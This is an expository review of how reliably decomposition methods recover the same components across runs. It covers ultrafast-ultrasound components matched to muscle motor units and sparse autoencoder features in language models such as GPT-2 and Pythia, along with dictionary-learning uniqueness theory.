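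### Repeatable maps in ultrasound images

Muscle fibres move when they contract, so motor units can also be studied without recording voltages. Ultrafast ultrasound images a slice of the muscle thousands of times a second, and a computer uses the images to estimate how fast the tissue is moving at each point. Decomposing these velocities gives components, each with a map of where the tissue moves and a signal showing when. Some components correspond to motor units, but in earlier studies many did not match any firing pattern from an EMG.

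Rohlén, Carbonaro and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially repeatable components from ultrafast ultrasound are associated with motor unit activity*, tested whether repeatability could identify the components that correspond to motor units. They reasoned that a neuron's firing rate varies, but the muscle fibres it controls stay in the same place during a steady isometric contraction. The spatial map of a real motor unit should therefore recur throughout the recording.

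Five people contracted the biceps at 2 to 10 per cent of maximum force. An ultrasound probe recorded for eight seconds at a time, at 2,500 images a second, while a grid of 64 electrodes that ultrasound can pass through recorded the surface EMG. The EMG decomposition found 99 motor units in 20 recordings, and these served as the reference. The analysis of each recording had five steps:

1. Cut the recording into seven two-second epochs, each starting one second after the last.
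2. Divide the images, which covered 20 by 40 mm, into five overlapping regions and extract 25 components from each region with a form of ICA. This gives 125 components per epoch.
3. Reduce each map to its brightest area, using k-means to sort the pixels by intensity.
4. For each map in the first epoch, find the map with the highest Jaccard overlap in each of the other six epochs. The average of these six overlaps is the component's repeatability score.
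5. Join the signals that belong to the selected maps and average them around the firing times of each EMG motor unit. If a signal is related to the motor unit, a twitch remains. If it is not, the movements largely cancel.

Rohlén and colleagues repeated the averaging with artificial noise and random spike trains, then set the minimum twitch amplitude at three standard deviations above the mean of the resulting amplitudes. If several components passed this threshold for the same motor unit, they matched the unit to the component with the largest twitch.

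Thirty-five of the 99 motor units had a match. The matched components had an average overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.26 for components whose twitches were below the noise threshold. The lowest overlap among the matched components was 0.38, which became the cut-off for calling a component repeatable.

The positions of the matched components provide some independent support, because the matching did not use position. The centre of the ultrasound map was on average 5.4 mm to one side of the centre of the motor unit's action potential on the skin. Two points placed at random along the 40 mm width of the image would be about 13 mm apart on average. The maps were also about 4 mm across, similar to the motor unit territories that other researchers have measured with needles. However, the largest sideways distance between the centres was nearly 16 mm, so position does not support every match.

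### What the cut-off can show

The study's main result is that all the matched components were repeatable, with an overlap above the cut-off of 0.38. This was certain because the cut-off came from the matched components themselves.

Overlap is still related to whether a component matches a motor unit. If it were not, the lowest overlap among the 35 matched components would probably fall in the bottom few per cent of all components. But that lowest overlap was 0.38, and by the paper's figures at least 86 per cent of all components had a lower one.

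A proper test would set the cut-off using some participants and apply it to others. Further matched components of the same kind would probably pass the cut-off, since a new value has only about a 1 in 36 chance of being lower than all 35 earlier ones. New participants could differ more, as one of the five had no matched motor units, probably because of poor image quality.

The matching procedure also favours repeatable maps. The signals joined in step 5 should all come from the same source if the map recurs, but otherwise they come from seven largely unrelated components. A motor unit that the algorithm isolated well in only one epoch would therefore produce a weak average twitch and could easily go unmatched. As a partial check, Rohlén and colleagues decomposed the full eight seconds in one piece, without requiring repetition. They found 36 matches, so the requirement does not seem to have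 excluded many motor units.

They did not report how much overlap would arise by chance, and choosing the best of 25 maps raises that level. If every map were a disc 4 mm across, placed at random in a region of 20 by 20 mm, the best of 25 would overlap a given disc in the first epoch by about 0.3 on average. After averaging over six epochs, roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the random discs would score above 0.38, but hardly any would reach 0.61. Real maps are less regular than discs, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 0.38 is a low cut-off. One based on shuffled or simulated maps would be easier to interpret.

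### Repeatable components without a motor unit

Most of the repeatable components did not match a motor unit:

| | Average per recording | Total in 20 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 125 | 2,500 |
| Repeatable components | 6.5 | about 130 |
| Motor units found by EMG | 4.9 | 99 |
| Motor units with a matching component | 1.8 | 35 |

Only about 27 per cent of the repeatable components therefore matched a known motor unit. Rohlén and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the others are motor units.

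The paper's figure of 14 per cent does not fit these counts. The abstract gives it as the share of components that were repeatable, but 6.5 out of 125 is 5.2 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives it as the share that matched motor units, but if that means 35 out of 2,500, the share is 1.4 per cent.

A possible explanation is that the 14 per cent includes duplicates and the 6.5 does not. Fourteen per cent of 125 is 17.5 components, or 2.7 times 6.5. Any point in the image lies in 2.5 of the five overlapping regions on average, so the algorithm could find the same source two or three times. The paper describes merging three such components into one. The spread of the overlaps also suggests that more than 5.2 per cent of the original components were repeatable. The overlaps for the unmatched components had a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.26. If only about 4 per cent of them had been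 above 0.38, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.23.

There are several candidate explanations for the unmatched repeatable components, and they have different implications:

- Some may be motor units that the surface EMG missed. Ultrasound reaches deeper, and the EMG decomposition found only about five motor units per recording. An intramuscular reference could confirm some of these.
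- Some may be duplicates from overlapping regions, if the reported count still includes them. These are real, but they are not additional motor units.
- Some may be parts of one motor unit. Contracting muscle fibres can twist, so that one side of the territory moves towards the skin while the other moves away. The algorithm looks for spatially independent maps and may return the two sides as separate components. Rohlén and colleagues show two possible examples, in which neighbouring maps matched the same motor unit with opposite twitches.
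- Some may be movements of other tissue. A pulsing blood vessel or a sheet of connective tissue stays in place for eight seconds just as muscle fibres do. Recording the relaxed muscle would help to identify movements that do not depend on contraction.

All seven epochs came from a single contraction, so anything that stayed in one place could repeat across them. Neighbouring epochs also shared one second of data, but this affected only one of the six comparisons with the first epoch.

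### Agreement between algorithms

Another way to look for repetition is to change the algorithm. Rohlén, Yu and Grönlund (2022), in *Comparison of decomposition algorithms for identification of single motor units*, applied four algorithms with various settings to 64 two-second ultrasound recordings from nine people. As a reference, they used 91 motor unit firing patterns detected by a needle in the biceps. For each pattern, they selected the nearby component whose firing times best matched it.

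Even the settings that worked found only two to nine motor units with a rate of agreement of at least 75 per cent. Of the six settings compared with the reference setting, five agreed with it completely about which motor units these were, after allowing for differences in how many each found. They also failed on largely the same motor units. Agreement between these algorithms therefore seems to depend mostly on which motor units are easy to detect.

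The sixth setting found three motor units that no other setting found. If researchers had kept only the components that several algorithms returned, they would have rejected these three, even though the needle recording supported them.

That is weaker support than the same rate of agreement between two EMG recordings would give, because the comparison counted spikes as matching when they were up to 30 milliseconds apart. For a neuron that fires ten times a second, windows of 30 milliseconds on either side of each spike cover 60 per cent of the recording. An unrelated spike train with the same firing rate could therefore reach a rate of agreement of about 0.43 by chance, and choosing the best of many components would raise this figure.

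### Movements that do not simply add up

The 2023 study also found 64 motor units in the surface EMG that had no matching ultrasound component. Some may have been outside the ultrasound image, but later work suggests that the model used to decompose the ultrasound also contributed to the mismatch. Like the model for EMG, this model assumes that each source adds its own contribution to the recording, regardless of what the other sources are doing.

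Lubel, Grandi Sgambato and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Linearity in Motor Unit Velocity Twitch Dynamics*, tested this assumption in a shin muscle. They used surface EMG to follow 170 motor units in ten people at 5, 10 and 20 per cent of maximum force, and measured tissue movement after each firing. A motor unit's average twitch became smaller as force rose and more units became active. In a second experiment, with electrodes inside the muscle, they found that a motor unit could affect a very close neighbour's movement more than the neighbour affected its own, possibly because the two units differed in size.

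This may help explain why ultrasound decomposition performs much better in simulations than in people. In simulations with up to 20 active motor units, where the movements add up exactly, it detects 75 to 95 per cent of the units, with a rate of agreement of 90 per cent. In real muscles at low force, Lubel and colleagues report that it detects about 30 per cent of those that a needle detects, with a rate of agreement of about 75 per cent.

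Interactions between motor units could also produce some of the extra repeatable components. If two neighbouring motor units together move the tissue differently from the sum of their separate movements, the algorithm might use a third component to represent the difference. That component would recur while both units stayed active, even though no third unit exists. Researchers could check for this by comparing a contraction in which both units fire with a weaker contraction in which only one fires.

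## How often sparse autoencoder features recur

Researchers have no independent way to check a language model's features, so they have mostly tested whether the features recur. The easiest way is to retrain the SAE on the same activations with a different random seed. From 3 per cent to more than 80 per cent of the features recur, depending on the type of SAE, its settings and the rule for matching features.

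### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. A feed-forward block processes each token separately. The training data was eight billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection also used to train Pythia. Every SAE received the same tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

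A feature counted as shared only if Hungarian matching gave it the same counterpart in the other SAE for both encoder and decoder vectors, with both cosine similarities above 0.7. By this rule, 42 per cent of features were shared between two SAEs trained from different seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

Using nearest-neighbour matching instead gave almost the same share. But an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, gives 53 per cent for what appears to be the same set-up and rule. Neither text explains the difference, so the 42 per cent figure is best treated as approximate.

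Paulo and Belrose then added seven more seeds. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each run, only about 1 per cent would miss all eight times (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so some features must be much more repeatable than others. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. Some features would therefore probably have no counterpart even with more seeds.

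### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-2, an older small language model. The activations came from layer 7 of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on one billion tokens. They scored each feature by its reappearance probability p̂, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a matching decoder direction. A feature with a match in 76 of them scores 0.8.

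The scores had two peaks, one near 1 and a smaller one near 0, with a mean of about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if it scores at most 0.05. In this set-up, 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. The remaining 38 per cent must reappear in roughly 60 to 65 per cent of runs on average to give the overall mean of 0.75. Another table in the paper gives 45 per cent stable and 8 per cent unstable for the same model, layer and dictionary size.

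The mean score, 75 per cent, is also the share of features expected to have a match in any one other run. It is therefore the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, although it comes from a different model, a dictionary half the size and a matching rule that doesn't use the encoder.

### Settings that change the result

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

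| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
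| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

The ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Greater repeatability does not always come with worse reconstruction. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features explained the same share of the variance as the TopK SAE with 80, and had only a third as many unstable features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK. They cite earlier studies of GPT-2 in which ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries shared more than 90 per cent of their features between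 seeds.

A larger k makes TopK features less repeatable in both studies. Lim, Dasari and colleagues raised k much further in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions, and called a feature stable if it had a match in each of two other seeds. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of the features were stable with k = 64, 56 per cent with k = 128 and 3 per cent with k = 256. A k of 256 is half the number of dimensions, so sparsity hardly limits the possible solutions. Most of the features at that setting had also stopped firing or fired very rarely, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

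Lim and colleagues define "stable" more loosely than Gerasimov and colleagues do. A feature that reappears in 80 per cent of runs has a 64 per cent chance of matching in both other runs when there are three seeds, so it would often count as stable with three seeds but not with 96.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6 to 47 per cent on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22 to 9 per cent on layer 4 of GPT-2. The share also varied with depth. With the smaller dictionary, it was 22 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3 per cent at layer 10.

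Longer training makes features recur more often in all of these studies, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features dropped early and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens moved only about 2 per cent of the dictionary out of the unstable group, so short training can't explain all of the instability in this set-up.

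### An average of 0.80 and a share of 30 per cent

Song and colleagues dispute the view that SAE features are inherently unrepeatable. With TopK SAEs, they reached a PW-MCC (the average cosine over one-to-one matched pairs) of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Google's Gemma-2-2B. These results are compatible with the 30 per cent from Llama 3 8B, because the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Song and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B |
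|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Activations | Feed-forward output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Result | 30% shared | 42% shared | Average cosine 0.82 | Average cosine 0.79 |

Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a share above a threshold, and Paulo and Belrose's rule also requires the encoders to agree. But their Pythia SAEs would score lower on an average as well. The average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so the overall average must be below 0.72. (This similarity includes the encoder, which PW-MCC leaves out.)

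Song and colleagues also selected their settings for repeatability. For each type of SAE, they tried six levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the 0.82 is an achievable score rather than a typical one. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was k = 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits the finding that a small k helps.

Dictionary size may account for some of the difference on Pythia, but it's unlikely to be decisive, because the Gemma SAEs had 65,536 features and still averaged 0.79. The effect of training is hard to judge. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues did, but in much larger batches, so they updated the weights only about half as many times. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups.

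The studies also differ on which type of SAE is most repeatable. The standard ReLU SAE came last in Song and colleagues' comparison, at 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma. Dead features are a plausible explanation, because PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary. The standard SAE on Pythia had many features that were rarely or never active, and their directions were unlikely to match. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that reactivates dead features.

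Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. Two dictionaries must be identical, up to order and scale, if no two different combinations of k features produce the same activation vector, reconstruction is perfect, and the data contain a rich enough set of combinations. The theorem guarantees this with k·C(F, k)² suitable examples, where F is the number of features and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For F = 16,384 and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples, but the SAEs were trained on only 500 million tokens. Song and colleagues therefore describe their language model results as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a case covered by the theorem.

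Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. In a simulation with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, the formula requires 940,800 examples. With 50,000, TopK SAEs of the right size reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. Standard SAEs reached 0.63, which may be little better than chance. In eight dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to a given direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it, though one-to-one matching lowers this somewhat.

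In this simulation, agreement between runs rose and fell with agreement with the true directions, but the two could differ. When the SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, its average cosine with the truth was 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77, because each SAE had learned several good copies of the same direction and the copies differed between runs. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the averages were 0.75 with the truth and 0.60 between runs. Researchers do not know which of these cases a real language model resembles.

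### What the missing features are like

A feature that does not recur can still have a clear description. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activates it, then predict from the description whether the feature would be active on new passages. Its accuracy averaged 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Features found in more of the nine SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one also scored well.

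For instance, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had an accuracy of 0.87, although its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its large contrast, but it shows that a pattern captured well in one training run can be missing from another.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the descriptions of stable and unstable features differ systematically. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions,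 GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

Matched features also tend to have similar descriptions when their directions are close. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

To see how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable and unstable features. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. This removed about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group as from the stable group. They then measured the explained variance, and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much worse it predicted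 the next token.

Switching off unstable features lowered the explained variance slightly and had a modest effect on prediction, while switching off far fewer stable features did much more damage on both measures. This is evidence that the stable features carry most of the information GPT-2 needs at this layer. The experiment is less informative about any single feature because it removed random groups. A feature that is active on a few rare words could matter a great deal for those words but hardly change an average over all text. The weak effect also doesn't show that the unstable features are noise, since together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run.

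### Firing frequency

These studies all find that some of the rarest features recur poorly, but they disagree about the rest. In Song and colleagues' data, similarity between runs rises steadily with how often a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose report that the features that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none. However, a significant number of unmatched features fired more often than the average feature found in every run.

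Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency alone predicts stability. They scored it by the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M and 0.49 on GPT-2, which makes it a weak predictor at best.

Much of this conflict may arise because the studies covered different ranges of feature frequency. Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' data, the lowest average similarities, 0.51 and 0.74, belong to features that fired less than about 54 times per million. More than 80 per cent of the features fired between 54 and 26,700 times per million, and across that range the average rises only from 0.84 to 0.89. Similarity therefore seems to depend little on frequency except among very rare features.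 The difference in frequency ranges cannot explain the frequent but unmatched features that Paulo and Belrose found.

Lim and colleagues found that crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor of recurrence. Crowding alone scored 0.82, and a combination of six measurements from a single run scored 0.87. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

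Crowding could have produced this result artificially, because a feature with many neighbours has more chances of a false match. Lim and colleagues therefore checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation between their activities was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, so most matches appear to be genuine. A researcher with only one SAE can use these measurements to estimate which features would recur, but the estimate has every limitation of the seed test it was trained to predict.

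### A language model with random weights

High recurrence would be weak evidence that features are real if SAEs produced it from any activations. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with the same settings on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing.

A large share of the features from the trained GPT-2 were stable over a wide range of matching thresholds, while most features from the random network were unstable. Descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, so a convincing description is not enough to show that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

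In the control, the same optimiser did not produce the stable features from the random network's activations, so the optimiser alone is unlikely to create them. The features depend on something that training adds to the activations, but it is unclear what, because training changes many properties of the activations at once, including how many dimensions they fill. An SAE could respond reliably to one of these properties without finding the units the network computes with.

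### Changing only the seed

Gerasimov and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose all gave every run the same data in the same order. Song and colleagues also kept the data set fixed, and note that they did not systematically test changes in the data or the language model. These experiments therefore test how features depend on the optimiser, not how they depend on the sample of text.

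Adding seeds does not show whether a feature would recur in SAEs trained on different text, because every run uses the same billion tokens. For a feature that reappears in half of the 96 runs on GPT-2, the standard error of the estimated recurrence rate is about 5 percentage points, but this covers only variation between starting points. If the billion tokens happened to include thousands of copies of one legal notice, a feature that responded to its wording could reappear in all 96 SAEs.

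Training SAEs on the same data in the same order can also raise their agreement, because they receive similar updates at the same steps. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their seeds easier to match. A seed test with a shared data order may therefore overstate how repeatable the features would be in ordinary retraining.

### Other texts

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of the features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference when the SAE was trained on 5 million vectors, and 29 per cent did when it was trained on 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 25 million, so, as with longer training, the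 features kept changing after reconstruction had almost stopped improving.

The 29 per cent reflects the effect of the seed as well as the sample. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations would still disagree somewhat if they started from different seeds, and that disagreement is the baseline for judging the smaller samples. A split-sample test would compare the agreement between SAEs trained on separate halves of the documents with the agreement between SAEs that differ only in their seed. If the two were equally high, the choice of text would matter little.

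Ghosh and colleagues also prove when an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data should learn the same features as one trained on all of it. The two dictionaries converge as the amount of data grows if the runs have the same objective, both samples represent the same population, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique up to the order of its features. More data can reduce sampling error but can't make the solution unique, so two runs can still learn different dictionaries if several are equally good.

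The kind of text used to train the SAE may also matter. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues, who argue that outside text collections can contain material unlike anything the language model learned from. Training the SAE on text the model had generated made the features more consistent across seeds. This suggests that part of the instability depends on the choice of text and not only on the optimiser, though it is still a comparison between seeds.

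### Other layers and language models

The cosine between feature directions from two different language models is meaningless. The models' activation vectors can have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the tenth coordinate in one model does not correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and match features that are active in the same places, or compare how the features in each model are arranged relative to one another.

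According to Lim and colleagues' summary, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAE feature spaces are similar across language models, especially in the middle layers. This is weaker than a match between individual features, because two feature spaces can have similar geometry even if they are divided into different features.

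Similar properties mark the repeatable features in different models. Lim and colleagues trained their predictor on Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-160M, where it scored 0.85, almost as well as one trained on that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than chance, until they rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's range. It then scored 0.77, against 0.82 for a predictor trained on GPT-2. These results do not show that the models contain the same features.

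Researchers can directly compare layers within one language model because all layers write to the same residual stream. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Matching features across layers is a harder test than matching them across seeds, because the activations differ between layers. But the test is not independent, since most of what the next layer receives is a copy of what the previous layer passed on.

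Such comparisons can be misleading when the SAEs share a seed. Two SAEs that begin with identical directions can end with similar ones partly because neither has moved far from its starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to the good matches an earlier study found between layers of Gemma 2.

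## Real structure that does not repeat

About a tenth of the features in the GPT-2 experiment almost never reappeared in another run. They may have been noise, but runs can also produce different features because several descriptions of the same structure fit the data equally well, or because a source is too rare or weak to be detected in every run.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of at most k patterns from a dictionary of m patterns. In symbols, x = Wf, where the columns of W are the patterns and f is k-sparse, meaning that it has at most k non-zero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, work out when such data allow only one dictionary of this size, up to the order and scale of its patterns. Their main requirement is the spark condition:

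Wf = Wf′ implies f = f′, for all k-sparse f and f′

The condition means that two different combinations of k patterns never add up to the same vector. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k patterns that equals zero. The condition therefore holds exactly when every set of 2k patterns is linearly independent. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) writes it as k < spark(W)/2, where the spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent.

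The case k = 2 shows why this helps. Inputs that contain patterns 1 and 2 fill one plane, and inputs that contain patterns 1 and 3 fill another. Any other dictionary that rebuilds these inputs from two patterns at a time must reproduce both planes. The planes meet only along the direction of pattern 1, so that dictionary must contain this direction too.

For a given dictionary, the argument works with k + 1 random inputs from every possible set of k patterns, which is enough at (k + 1)·C(m, k) inputs in total. For Song and colleagues' simulation with 16 patterns, this lowers the requirement from 940,800 inputs to 2,240. If the sets are drawn at random, 44,800 inputs give a unique answer with a probability of at least 95 per cent, by Hillar and Sommer's result. That helps explain why 50,000 were enough. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with k = 20, even (k + 1)·C(m, k) is about 10⁶⁷ inputs.

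The activations of a language model may break several of the theorem's conditions:

- The number of active features may vary from input to input, and nobody knows the true k or m.
- Reconstruction is not exact. The TopK SAEs with k = 64 on GPT-2 left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained, and different dictionaries can leave out different parts.
- Some sets of 2k patterns may be dependent. Three patterns in one plane are enough to break the condition for any k above 1. In Lim and colleagues' least repeatable SAEs, 2k equalled the number of dimensions of the activations, the highest value at which the condition can hold at all.
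- The text may not contain enough different combinations of features.

Training may also miss the unique solution when there is one. Song and colleagues point out that researchers can check the spark condition, which is one of the requirements for uniqueness. It holds if an encoder recovers f from Wf for every k-sparse f, because then two different k-sparse codes can't produce the same vector. Researchers can't use this check to establish that the data contain enough combinations, since that depends on the true codes.

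### Several features in one plane

If patterns 1, 2 and 3 all lie in one plane, the two planes in the argument above are the same, so they do not determine a unique line. Different runs can then return different axes.

SAE activities cannot be negative, so two directions can't cover a plane, but three spaced 120 degrees apart can. Suppose one run learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another learns 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of each run, so both runs reproduce it exactly with at most two active features. For example, a point at 30 degrees, one unit from the origin, needs activities of 1.15 and 0.58 in either run. But the closest directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

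Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic data set to test this mechanism, with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty are generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each example is the sum of eight features with equal weights. Any 16 of the generic directions are independent, as the spark condition requires for k = 8, but any three of the 20 in the plane are dependent. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on these examples with different seeds.

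The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared about 25 per cent of the time and matched the true directions much less closely. The same pattern held for other values of k and for shared subspaces of other sizes. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not cover a dictionary that only partly meets its conditions, but in these runs the poor recovery was mostly limited to the features in the shared subspace.

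If the eight features are drawn evenly from the 100, about half of the examples contain at least two features from the plane. The SAE receives only their sum, a single point in the plane, which it can rebuild from two directions however many true features were added.

But different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain the 25 per cent. If a run placed four evenly spaced directions in the plane, any other direction in it would be within 45 degrees of one of them and would pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The runs must therefore have placed few directions in the plane, or directions that point partly out of it. The measured overlap between seeds is consistent with this. The subspaces learned for this group were clearly more alike than random ones, but that doesn't show that every run recovered the plane.

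The 20 true features were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took the examples in which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other features. If the SAE has identified the generic features correctly, the remainder is close to one of the true features in the plane. They grouped these remainders into 20 clusters, whose centres matched the true features substantially better than the SAE's own directions did. The procedure relies on knowing that there are 20 features, and putting the new directions back into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

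### The unstable features of GPT-2

In GPT-2, the true features are unknown, so Gerasimov and colleagues examined the space that the unstable features occupy. They first measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. The effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where the p_i are the set's singular values, rescaled to add up to one. It equals n when the directions spread evenly over n dimensions. Out of 768 dimensions, the unstable features filled about 450 to 500, while sets of stable features of the same size filled about 620.

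They then tested whether this space recurs across runs. They took the main directions of the unstable features in one run, projected the unstable features of another run onto them, and measured how much of the squared length remained. The directions from one run approximated the unstable features of another well, although few individual features had a match.

In a second test, a simple classifier was trained on one run to distinguish unstable features from the rest using only their directions. It worked about as well on other runs as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of unstable. Labelling every feature as unstable would score about 0.2. The unstable features therefore lie in much the same region across seeds.

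This is good evidence that the unstable features are not arbitrary, but the subspace has 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. A random subspace of that size would keep 59 per cent of the squared length of a random direction, so the high overlap is partly due to chance. Measuring all the unstable features together also cannot distinguish one large region from many small planes, and only the small planes would closely resemble the synthetic model. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results support one mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable feature.

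Another of their experiments suggests that directions with low repeatability can be useful. They built an SAE from the features that reappeared most often across runs and trained it briefly. Some of its features then moved towards directions that reappear less often. Training that rewards accurate reconstruction would be unlikely to move features towards these directions if they were only noise.

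### Concepts on a curved surface

Some concepts vary continuously and may not correspond to separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one such concept. The activations for days of the week formed a ring, and those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. The paper models an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few such shapes, called manifolds. An ordinary feature is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray.

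An SAE can represent a surface in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small, fixed group of features spans the space around the surface and the whole group is active everywhere on it. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch of the surface. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many features overlap and no small group accounts for the surface.

Patches have no natural boundaries. Suppose that one run covers a ring with 12 features, each active on an arc of 30 degrees, and that a second run does the same with every arc shifted by 15 degrees. Both runs describe the ring equally well. The nearest directions across the two runs have a cosine of 0.97, so they would count as matches. But the two features in each matched pair are active together on only a third of the inputs that activate either, so the runs could fail a comparison based on activity. On a surface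 that bends through more dimensions, the cosines could be low as well.

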